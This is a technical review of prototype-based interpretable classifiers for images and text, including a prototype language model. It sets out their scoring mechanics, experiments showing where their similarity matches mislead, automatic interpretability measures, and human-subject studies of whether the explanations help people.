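PIP-Net, published in 2023, uses only positive evidence. It has no separate layer of prototypes. As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, each number in a latent patch serves as the score for one prototype. At every position in the image, a softmax makes these scores add up to 1, so that a patch can match only one prototype strongly. For each prototype k, the network keeps the highest score s_k found anywhere in the image. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which tests PIP-Net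 on chest X-rays, gives the score for class c as

score(c) = Σ w(c, k) s_k, with every weight w(c, k) at least 0

Training pushes most weights to zero, so the classifier works like a scoring sheet that lists a few prototypes for each class and the points each one adds. The reader sees where in the image each listed prototype matched best.

The positive weights also let the program decline to answer when no part of an image resembles any prototype in particular. The scores for such a patch may spread out across the prototypes. The version in *MedicalPatchNet* has 768 of them, so an even spread would give each only about 0.0013. When this happens across the whole image, every class score is close to zero. ProtoPNet can't abstain this way, because its final softmax turns even very low class scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

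The scoring sheet can't account for some kinds of evidence. A feature that rules out a disease can only raise the scores of the alternatives, not lower that disease's score. Because the network keeps only the best match for each prototype, a second lesion of the same kind doesn't add to the score. The features may also be hard to name. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net frequently encounter prototypes that represent no clear concept.

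### Prototypes with flexible shapes

ProtoPNet's rectangles can leave it unclear what a prototype represents. Elhadri and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts neighbourhoods by house price. Its rectangles cover several elements of a street scene, so a reader cannot tell which element the network associates with high prices and may assume it is the one they expected.

Deformable ProtoPNet makes a prototype out of several pieces that can move relative to one another. For each new photograph, an extra layer calculates how far each piece should shift before the comparison. A prototype can then match a bird whose head is turned or whose wing is raised. ProtoViT's backbone is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into small squares and relates every square to every other. ProtoViT splits each prototype into sub-prototypes and drops the irrelevant ones, so prototypes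 can cover areas of different sizes.

Both designs show the reader a group of small patches instead of one large rectangle. The group can follow the outline of a wing more closely and include less background. It also gives the reader more to compare, since each patch has its own counterpart in the new photograph, and the counterparts may be arranged differently. ProtoConcepts, another design in the survey, keeps the rectangle but shows several training patches for each prototype, so that a reader can look for what they have in common. None of these designs names that common feature.

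### Cases chosen after training

Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and select whole training cases to show alongside its decisions. ProtoDash, for example, picks cases one at a time and gives each a weight, so that the weighted selection matches the distribution of a data set as closely as possible. A bank could use it to show a rejected loan applicant a few similar applicants whom the bank's model also rejected.

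This kind of post-hoc explanation works with any classifier and does not reduce its accuracy, but there is less guarantee that it reflects how the classifier reached its decision. The loan model never compared the applicant with the cases shown, so choosing other cases would not change its answer. In a prototype network, by contrast, removing a prototype changes the scores. The selected cases can still help describe the data or the people the model tends to reject.

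Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, measured how closely a post-hoc prototype model can follow the original model. They asked large language models (LLMs), networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, to classify texts such as hotel reviews. They then trained a second classifier, ProtoSurE, to imitate the LLM's answers. ProtoSurE compares each sentence of a review with prototypes, which it displays as sentences from the training data. In one example, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds their product, 0.87, to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The positive total is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for the negative class.

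Across four LLMs and four data sets, ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the LLM 89.6% of the time on average. Wei and colleagues list results for three of the models, with agreement ranging from 70.2% to 98.6%. By Rudin's argument, about a tenth of the explanations account for an answer that the LLM did not give.

ProtoSurE and the LLM could also give the same answer for different reasons, so Wei and colleagues deleted the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked as most important and asked the LLM again. The LLM's answer changed 16.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% to 13.2% when four established methods chose the sentence. The figures are low partly because a review often contains several sentences that support the same answer. They suggest that ProtoSurE finds influential sentences more often than the older methods, although the arithmetic about the spotless room was done by ProtoSurE, not the LLM.

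### Classifying text with built-in prototypes

Researchers have also built prototypes into text classifiers. A language model turns a text into a point in latent space, and the classifier measures the distance from that point to learned prototypes. Readers see each prototype as training texts that lie near it.

ProtoTEx (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. It is based on the network of Li and colleagues, with 20 prototypes and the language model BART-large as its encoder. When it labels a sentence as propaganda, it shows the reader the training sentences closest to the prototypes that most influenced the decision. One such training sentence contains the phrase "witch hunt", but the reader has to work out that this phrase is what matters.

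A sentence without propaganda is a harder case because it contains nothing to point to. Das and colleagues give the non-propaganda class a single "negative" prototype, which represents ordinary sentences in general. They measured performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. ProtoTEx averaged 0.75 over the two classes, the same as BART-large without prototypes. A version without the negative prototype averaged only 0.62, though it also used a simpler training procedure. The negative prototype helps the classifier more than the reader, because one ordinary sentence is weak evidence that another is free of propaganda.

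*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) added a layer of prototypes to five language models and tested them on up to seven tasks each. Accuracy ranged from 0.9 percentage points below the original model's to 6.1 points above it. Proto-lm also highlights the words that had the most weight in the text's representation.

Its accuracy kept rising until there were about 1,000 prototypes, close to the 1,024 numbers that the language model uses to represent a text. Accuracy also rose slightly when each training text pulled more prototypes toward it at once, but more of the prototypes then shared the same nearest text. That is worse for the reader, who sees the same example several times. Xie and colleagues concede that the method is only as interpretable as the language model underneath, which still determines what lies close together.

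ProtoLens (Wei and Zhu, 2025) compares prototypes with passages shorter than a sentence, since one sentence in a film review can praise the acting and criticise the plot. For each prototype, it measures the similarity of short runs of words throughout the review, then fits bell curves to these similarities to estimate the position and length of the best match. In a positive review, the phrase "highly entertaining flick" has a similarity of 0.708, which, multiplied by a weight of 0.985, adds about 0.70 points. A passage about great actors adds 0.68, and one about a funny crime comedy adds 0.14.

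A reader can check these matches more easily than a match between whole reviews, but some are still puzzling. In one negative review, the words "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" match a prototype for frustration and lower the score by 0.55 points, though out of context they could just as well be praise.

ProtoLens has 10 to 100 prototypes, far fewer than proto-lm. It was more accurate than MPNet, the language model it builds on, on all seven data sets, by 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points. The largest gain was on film reviews from IMDb, where MPNet was a weak standard of comparison because its accuracy of 84.6% was below the 87.7% of a simple classifier based on word counts. Wei and Zhu warn that biases in the training data can carry over into the prototypes and the explanations.

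### A language model built on prototypes

The text classifiers choose among a few labels, while *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies prototypes to a language model's main task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). An ordinary model turns the text so far into a list of numbers z, called the hidden state. It then multiplies z by a table of weights W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The paper's design, PRISM, adds a set of prototypes, which are learned lists of numbers, each the same length as z.

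For each prediction, PRISM measures the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the highest few. Each remaining similarity aᵢ multiplies its prototype pᵢ, and the sum of these products approximates z. The part of z that the prototypes fail to reproduce is the residual, r. The scores for the next token are then

Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

Each prototype therefore favours a fixed list of tokens, Wpᵢ, and supports them more strongly when the text is more similar to it. For a children's story in which something broken "can be fixed with a little", one prototype supports "bit", another supports "help" and "work", and a third supports "love" and "care". Twelve more prototypes and the residual also contribute. A reader can look up training passages near each prototype. Another language model wrote the prototypes' short names afterwards, so the names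 are not part of the calculation.

PRISM has no projection step, so each prototype is the centre of a group of similar contexts rather than a copy of one. Ley and colleagues argue that a useful prototype should represent the range of words that could follow, whereas a single training passage has only one next word. Training keeps the prototypes close to real text by pulling the two toward each other, much as Li and colleagues did for images.

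The equation holds for any set of prototypes, even random ones, because the residual makes up whatever they miss. The prototypes explain a prediction only to the extent that it depends on them rather than on the residual. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing the prototypes raised the prediction error from 1.25 to about 9.3, while removing the residual raised it to about 1.9. The predictions depended mostly on the prototypes, but the residual also mattered. Removing it increased the error by 0.64, which nearly doubles the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between.

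Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models that had the same backbone and training text. The accuracies below are averages over seven standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Lower perplexity is better.

| Parameters and training text | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, PRISM (%) | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23 | 42.91 | 21.45 | 23.56 |
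| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20 | 44.88 | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35 | 45.22 | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89 | 48.95 | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.67 | 47.32 | 15.50 | 17.90 |

PRISM predicted text less well than the ordinary model in every pair. Its test accuracy ranged from 0.06 percentage points above the ordinary model's to 2.35 below. Random guessing would average about 36% on these tests, so the largest loss is about a sixth of the ordinary model's lead over guessing. With the Nemotron-CC text, PRISM needed five times as much training data to match the ordinary model. The one tie in accuracy came from a later run with better settings and at most 32 prototypes active at a time. The three smaller models allowed up to 256, too many for a person to read for every token. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so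 it is unknown how much performance a leading model would lose.

Changing the prototypes changes what PRISM writes. Ley and colleagues identified 86 of the 16,384 prototypes in the largest model as favouring sexual vocabulary and subtracted five times their usual contribution. Another language model rated 50,000 pairs of generated passages. Its average rating for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while its rating for text quality hardly changed. This intervention was stronger than switching the prototypes off. No comparable test is possible with cases that a program selects after the model has produced its output.

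They also added prototypes to an ordinary model that had already been trained, then trained it a little further. It predicted children's stories as well as a PRISM model trained from scratch. But the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest real context was at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the model trained from scratch, and the prototypes supplied 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94%. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model's prototypes lie close to real text.

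## What the network counts as similar

A prototype network compares two image patches by measuring the distance between the lists of numbers that represent them in latent space. Displaying the patches side by side informs the reader only if patches that are close in latent space also look alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* states that this must hold in both directions, so that two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. Experiments have found violations in both directions.

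### Patches a person can hardly tell apart

Photographs from different sources often differ in ways nobody notices. To imitate this, *This Looks Like That... Does it?* picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed all their training photographs with JPEG, a file format that saves space by discarding fine detail. At the 20% quality setting it used, JPEG leaves faint traces that most people would overlook. The paper then trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different backbone, on the mixed collection.

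For the test, they used new photographs of the compressed species, each in a compressed and an uncompressed version. When a network classified the compressed version correctly, they identified the prototype with the highest similarity score and measured its score on the uncompressed version. In the examples they show, the score drops sharply. The order of the prototypes also changes, so the scores don't all fall by the same amount. They give no average for the drop, so the evidence on similarity consists of selected cases.

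The accuracy results cover all the test photographs. The last two columns of the table are for networks trained with a remedy described below.

| Backbone | Compressed as in training (%) | Uncompressed (%) | With remedy, compressed (%) | With remedy, uncompressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

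The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, so those species account for the whole drop in accuracy. If about half of the photographs show these species, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points.

The networks had evidently learned that compression traces narrow the choice from 200 species to 100. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task. An ordinary network could have the same fault, but here the explanation is also misleading. It shows one bird's head next to another, which a reader will take as evidence about heads, and gives no sign that compression affected the match.

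The remedy was to compress each training photograph with 50% probability, whatever its species, so that compression no longer predicted the species. Accuracy became nearly equal on the two test sets. On uncompressed photographs, it was at most two percentage points lower than for networks trained on the original collection. The similarity scores also became much steadier, though some erratic changes remained.

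This works when somebody has anticipated the problem. The researchers suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound images could have a similar effect, and a reader is less likely to notice that something is wrong in those images than in a picture of a bird. Deliberate tampering with a photograph can also produce strong matches that look absurd to a person.

### Birds matched with cars

The condition can also fail when the network finds a strong match between things that look nothing alike. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, trained ProtoViT networks to recognise the usual 200 bird species but took the prototypes from photographs of cars. In one version they used car patches in otherwise ordinary training, and in another they swapped the patches in a way meant to preserve accuracy.

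| Backbone | Bird patches (%) | Car patches, ordinary training (%) | Car patches, deliberate swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 74.5 | 85.7 |

On a task where guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, replacing every bird patch with a piece of a car lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with the best backbone. When one of these networks correctly identified a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important match was between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Some other matches make a little more sense. For instance, the blue parts of a lazuli bunting were matched with blue parts of a car.

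The last layer can tell bird species apart even if the prototypes don't depict birds, as long as photographs of one species lie at characteristic distances from the prototypes in latent space. A surveyor can locate a house in a similar way, from its distances to landmarks such as a church, a bridge and a water tower.

Ordinary prototypes still have some meaning, because with ordinary training, using car patches instead of patches of the right species lowers accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. But the result shows that a network can be accurate and take every prototype from a real photograph without its matches meaning anything to a reader, though people often infer otherwise.

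Baniecki and Biecek also swapped in patches from 13 bird species that the networks had never been trained to recognise, and accuracy was between 79.7% and 85.6%. A reader would notice a headlight, but could easily miss this substitution when shown a small patch of feathers. Mismatches also occur without any swap. HIVE, a study with human participants cited by Elhadri and colleagues, found a clear gap between people's similarity ratings and a model's.

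### Alike in what respect

A reader who agrees that two patches look alike may still be wrong about why the network matched them. One ProtoPNet prototype shows a pair of red, webbed feet. It responds mainly to the colour red, though a person might expect it to match other birds with webbed feet.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* describes a way to find this out. A program alters a photograph in one respect at a time and checks how far the similarity score falls. To test hue, it shifts all the colours, so that a blue bird turns purple. To test saturation it mixes the photograph with a grey copy of itself, and to test contrast it mixes it with a uniform grey. It bends the picture along a wave to distort shapes, and smooths away fine detail to weaken texture. The importance of a characteristic for one match is

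importance = g − ĝ

where g is the similarity score for the original photograph and ĝ the score for the altered one, measured at the same place in the image.

A prototype also gets an overall importance for each characteristic, which is an average over all training photographs, weighted by each photograph's original score. A plain average would be misleading, because most photographs do not contain the feature and their scores barely change whatever the program does to them. If altering the hue lowers one photograph's score from 4 to 3 and leaves another's at 0.1, the plain average drop is 0.5 and the weighted average drop is 0.98.

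The strength of the alterations also matters, because an extreme change of colour would make colour seem important for every prototype. The researchers tuned the five alterations until each moved the training photographs the same average distance in latent space. This makes the alterations equally strong for the network, though not necessarily for a person.

They applied the test to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. Saturation and contrast had a moderate influence throughout. Hue, shape and texture mattered a lot for some prototypes and little for others. A prototype that seemed to show a red eye depended little on hue and also matched birds with black eyes. These birds shared its pattern of light and dark stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same to a person, yet one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

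Nobody knows the correct importance scores, so the researchers could not check theirs directly. Instead, they looked at photographs of other species that strongly matched the same prototypes, as with the black-eyed birds. This check is sensible, but they made it on only a handful of prototypes. They also acknowledge that the alterations overlap, since smoothing away texture can blur a shape. The importance scores are themselves a post-hoc explanation, which ProtoPNet was supposed to make unnecessary.

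Even a correct importance score is vague. *This Looks Like Those* points out that a reader who learns that texture is important still doesn't know which texture. Two later designs try to narrow this down within the network. LucidPPN explicitly includes colour when it explains a match, but Elhadri and colleagues note that it leaves out shape and texture. ProtoConcepts, the design in *This Looks Like Those*, shows several patches for each prototype.

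Most networks represent a prototype as a point, but ProtoConcepts uses a ball. Every patch inside the ball gets the same maximum score, and outside it the score falls with distance from the centre, as in ProtoPNet. Because the patches inside all score the same, the program can display any training patch from the ball without misrepresenting the calculation, so projection is no longer needed.

Balls that are too small may contain no training patches, while balls that are too large would collect patches with nothing in common. With small balls, only 61 of 202 prototypes had any training patch inside, and accuracy on birds was 81.5% after the program removed the empty ones and readjusted the last layer. With slightly larger balls, 188 prototypes remained and accuracy was 85.2%, close to the 85.5% the same network reached without balls.

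ProtoPNet explains its decision about a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a single patch showing a red throat, so a reader would naturally conclude that the decision depended on the red throat. For a similar match, ProtoConcepts shows several patches, and the throat is grey in some of them. The patches share a grey head and the transition to a white breast. However, the two networks were trained separately, so the ProtoConcepts patches cannot establish what ProtoPNet's prototype represented.

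In a small online test, people saw explanations for a network's two most probable species and tried to identify which one it had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test used only ten photographs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that viewers must still work out the common feature themselves.

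### Whether the highlighted region is the one that counted

A reader who compares two patches also assumes that the rectangles are in the right place, but they may not be. ProtoPNet draws them by stretching a 7 by 7 map of similarity scores over the photograph, and each cell of the map also holds information from outside the 32 by 32 pixel square at the same position.

A convolutional layer calculates each cell from a small window of neighbouring cells, commonly three by three. After two such layers a cell depends on a window of five by five, and after three on seven by seven. The backbone also repeatedly halves the grid, from 224 pixels per side to 7 cells, and each halving doubles the distance that windows in later layers cover. By the end of a deep backbone, a cell can depend on most or all of the photograph. If a cell over some foliage scores highly because of the bird's head beside it,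 the rectangle will surround the foliage. The smooth heat map also looks far more precise than it is, because it is made from only 49 numbers, one per cell.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured how much information about position is lost. They recorded how similar each position was to every other within an early layer, which still follows the layout of the photograph, and within the last layer. The two patterns agreed by only 10% to 23%, depending on the backbone, where 100% means they are identical. Adding a training penalty for disagreement raised the figures to between 31% and 74%. A network can therefore learn to keep its evidence roughly aligned with the matching position in the photograph, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

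Mikołaj Sacha and colleagues built a benchmark for the problem, which they call spatial misalignment. Its logic is simple: if the rectangle contains everything that produced the match, altering the pixels outside it should change nothing. Schlinge and colleagues describe two of its measures. One is the relative change in the similarity score,

|s − s′| / s

where s is the score before the alteration and s′ the score after it. If the woodpecker's wing, with its score of 4.392, dropped to 3.294 after changes elsewhere in the photograph, the result would be 25%. The other measure is how far the rectangle moves, calculated as 1 minus the area the old and new rectangles share divided by the area they cover together. A rectangle of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts sideways by half its width gets 0.67.

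Schlinge and colleagues used these measures, with random noise outside the rectangle, to test their own pictures, which trace each score back to the pixels. The pictures were most reliable for PIP-Net, less so for ProtoPNet, where wider areas of the image influenced the prototypes than the pictures showed, and least reliable for ProtoPool. Better ways of drawing the pictures therefore help only to the extent that the network's evidence is concentrated in one place. Random noise is also a fairly mild test, so a small change in the score would not prove that a rectangle contained all the evidence.

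ProtoPFaith, another repair for ProtoPNet's pictures, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here the contributors are the pixels, and the result is one prototype's similarity score. Suppose the score is 0 when both the bird's head and the background are hidden, 2 when only the head is visible, 1 when only the background is visible, and 5 when both are. Revealing the head adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 3. The background's share is 2. The shares add up to the full score of 5, and they include the background's contribution even if a stretched map would have put the rectangle on the head alone.

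For a whole photograph, the number of combinations doubles with every additional pixel, so a program has to approximate the Shapley values. Someone must also decide what a hidden pixel looks like, and that choice can affect each part's share. Shapley values better identify which parts of the image contributed, but a reader who knows that the head contributed 3 points still doesn't know whether they came from its colour or its shape.

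### Measuring interpretability automatically

Most papers on prototype networks illustrate their explanations with a few well-chosen pictures, so researchers have proposed measures that a program can compute for every prototype.

Huang and colleagues define two scores, consistency and stability, using the 15 body parts that people have marked in the bird photographs. For each photograph of a prototype's own species, the program places a box of 72 by 72 pixels at the point that best matches the prototype and lists the marked parts inside it. It counts a prototype as consistent if the same part falls inside the box in at least 80% of the photographs. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that are consistent. For the stability score, the program adds random noise to the photographs and records how often the list of parts stays exactly the same.

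The table gives the range over five backbones. The TesNet design gives each species its own set of nearly perpendicular directions in latent space.

| Design | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
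| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

By this measure, at least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes don't stand for any one part of a bird. Huang and colleagues' design does much better. The penalty that preserves position raises its consistency by two to six percentage points, and letting each prototype contribute only to its own species' score raises it more.

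They also observe that more accurate designs tend to be more consistent, and suggest that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. The tendency is real but not strict. For example, combining five ProtoTrees raised their accuracy by five percentage points but their consistency by only 0.4.

The consistency score has its own limits. It locates the best match on the same stretched map that can put a rectangle in the wrong place, so a low score may mean that the prototype is bad or only that its location was shown incorrectly. The box covers about a tenth of the image and can contain several parts at once. A high score can show that the match keeps landing on the head, for example, but not which feature of the head matters. The calculation also leaves out the patch that the reader sees as the prototype, so a car's headlight that always matched the bird's eye would count as perfectly consistent.

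Prototypes that represent whole inputs have no parts to check. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) proposes ProtoScore for these, tested mainly on time series such as heart recordings. It rates a set of prototypes from 0 to 1 on nine criteria and averages the results. Some criteria concern the classifier's behaviour, such as whether it gives a prototype the same label as the cases assigned to it, or whether small amounts of noise send a case to a different prototype. Others concern how the latent space is arranged: how far apart the prototypes are, how close each case is to its prototype, and whether every cluster of cases has a prototype near its centre. There is also a penalty for larger sets, exp(−0.08(M − 1)) for M prototypes, which gives 0.79 for four prototypes and about 0.5 for ten.

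The best average in their experiments was 0.76, but they warn that an average can hide a serious defect. One model for heart recordings had a middling overall score of 0.59. It scored 1.00 on matching labels but 0.00 on representing clusters, because every prototype was further from the centre of its cluster than a typical case was.

Most of ProtoScore's criteria use distances in the network's own latent space, so they don't test whether those distances are the right measure of similarity. A network that grouped recordings by the machine that made them could still score well. Monke and colleagues say that a program cannot assess whether prototypes fit what users already know, and they leave that to studies with people.

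Schlinge and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, applying 22 measures, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They used four image collections: the bird photographs, cars, animals against varying backgrounds, and animals labelled by visible attributes such as stripes. PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four. It also gave the shortest explanations for birds, with about 68 prototypes responding noticeably to a photograph, compared with 168 for ProtoPool and well over a thousand for ProtoPNet.

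They tested how stable the matches were by slightly changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue all at once, and adding a little noise, blur and JPEG compression. PIP-Net's matches changed least, partly because its training uses two altered copies of every photograph and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. This suggests that training can narrow the gap found in the compression experiment, although the compression here was much lighter, at 90% quality.

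On other measures, PIP-Net's lead was small or absent. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet's prototypes fell on the background less often than those of the other two designs. All three did poorly at keeping a prototype on the same body part, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. Schlinge and colleagues report that they could often guess what a prototype meant from one photograph, but it then matched something different in the next. Their networks were less accurate than the published ones, partly because they gave PIP-Net a coarser grid than its designers used, so the comparison may understate what each design can do.

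### What remains of the claim

Even in the network with car patches, the similarity scores multiplied by their weights still add up to the class scores, and the network predicts the species with the highest total. Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they sometimes account for an answer the model did not give. That objection does not apply to this sum, because the network used each term to compute its answer.

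Readers can misinterpret a similarity score. "This head has a similarity score of 6.499" is accurate if "similarity" means closeness in latent space. "It has the same red head" is the reader's own inference from two pictures, and the usual training does not ensure that it is true. ProPublica's conclusion about race in COMPAS, which Rudin criticised, rested on a similar inference. In an image patch showing red, webbed feet, colour and shape occur together, so a person cannot tell by looking which of them the network used. They would have to change one and see whether the score changes.

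## What people can predict, detect and correct with prototypes

Most users of a prototype network see an image, an answer and a few pairs of patches, and must decide from these whether to accept the answer. They can't alter the photograph and run the network again to test what produced a match. In studies, people could often work out which answer a prototype network gave, but they were much worse at noticing when it was wrong.

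### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They used bird photographs because few people know the species, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with two methods that explain a decision with a heat map. GradCAM produces the map for a network that is already trained, and BagNet is a network that sums evidence from small regions of the image.

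In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Correct prediction picked from four (%) |
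|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. A display of the best matches contains only evidence for the predicted species, so it can look convincing even when the prediction is wrong. Participants made this mistake least often with ProtoPNet. With ProtoTree, they judged 53.6% of all predictions correctly, which is not reliably better than guessing.

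Participants did best in the second task with the post-hoc heat maps, although Rudin's argument might suggest the opposite. A faithful explanation can still be harder to use. However, the figures in the last column come only from photographs that the network had classified correctly. When the network was wrong, participants with GradCAM picked the correct species 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run this version with the prototype networks, so HIVE does not show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when the network is wrong.

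The prototype displays were also simpler than the real explanations. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matches without most of the technical details, and made only the last two decisions in a ProtoTree path of up to ten steps. The poor result came from difficulty judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. Unfamiliarity with decision trees does not explain it, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree.

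### Whether the matches look alike

HIVE also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A high ProtoTree score is therefore not a reliable sign that the prototype and the region will look alike to a person.

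The evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker. Its scores aren't comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found no significant relationship. But the correlation in one of the two tasks was −0.52, where negative values indicate agreement. A correlation of that size with a p-value of 0.12 implies about ten data points, which is too few to detect moderate agreement reliably.

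In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) object that HIVE tested only two prototype designs on one collection of images. They add that people interpret rating scales differently, and that participants who don't know birds can't be expected to pick the right species. They also criticise HIVE for hiding the similarity scores and for using ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include part of the bird even when the network responded to the background.

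Their own experiments asked for choices instead of ratings and outlined the area of strongest response. They tested six prototype designs on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. The participants were online workers who had passed a qualifying test. In one experiment, they saw two prototypes at a time and chose which one, if either, marked a relevant part of the animal or car, or said that both did. In another, they used the same options to judge whether a prototype and its match showed the same thing. In a third, they saw the ten strongest prototypes for an image and guessed which class the network had chosen.

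| Design | Prototypes accepted (%) | Matches accepted (%) | Network's answer guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

SPARROW is a version of ProtoPNet with extra training penalties meant to keep prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. According to these results, the penalties did not achieve this in a way that people could see.

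The middle column supports HIVE's finding on similarity, although the method was different. No design reached 50%, even though Davoodi and colleagues tested only the most influential prototypes for each image. A good prototype can still be matched badly. Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes as pictures of a relevant part, but rejected more than half of its matches.

Davoodi and colleagues found an extreme case while preparing the experiments, when they trained TesNet on the seven animal groups with one prototype for each group. It reached about 88% accuracy, although the matches looked very unlike the prototypes. The network labels a photograph of a wolf correctly if the photograph is closer to the wolf prototype than to the other six, even if it is far from all seven. Using fewer prototypes gives the reader less to inspect, but each one has to represent everything in its class.

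Prototypes can also be recognisable but not very useful. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people about prototypes for ten everyday classes that need no expert knowledge. The participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. The researchers also trained the networks on computer-drawn scenes in which each class contained certain solid shapes, such as cubes and cones, to see what the networks learn when the right features are known. In one experiment, all of ProtoPNet's prototypes for one class showed background, yet the network was highly accurate.

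### Predicting the network's answer

People did far better at guessing which class the network had chosen. Workers who saw ProtoPNet's ten strongest prototypes were right 96.0% of the time. But Davoodi and colleagues labelled each prototype with its class number and its strength relative to the top match. A worker could find the answer by seeing which class number came up most often and most strongly, without judging any resemblance. The experiment also included only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer. The experiment shows that people can follow the addition at the end of the calculation, which was already open to inspection.

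ProtoPool's result shows a drawback of sharing prototypes between classes. Each of its prototypes came with three class numbers instead of one, and workers guessed the answer less than half the time. The ten strongest prototypes reproduced only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%. A small pool is easy to look through, but explaining one decision can involve most of its prototypes.

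Sinhamahapatra and colleagues removed the class numbers and asked people to identify a class from its prototypes. Participants chose the right one of the ten everyday classes 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with ProtoTree. ProtoTree's early prototypes apply to many classes, so they give people little help in identifying the one at the end of the path. ProtoPNet's score was high even though people found only 27% of the prototypes fully useful. A few clear pictures are enough to identify a class when the other nine look nothing like it.

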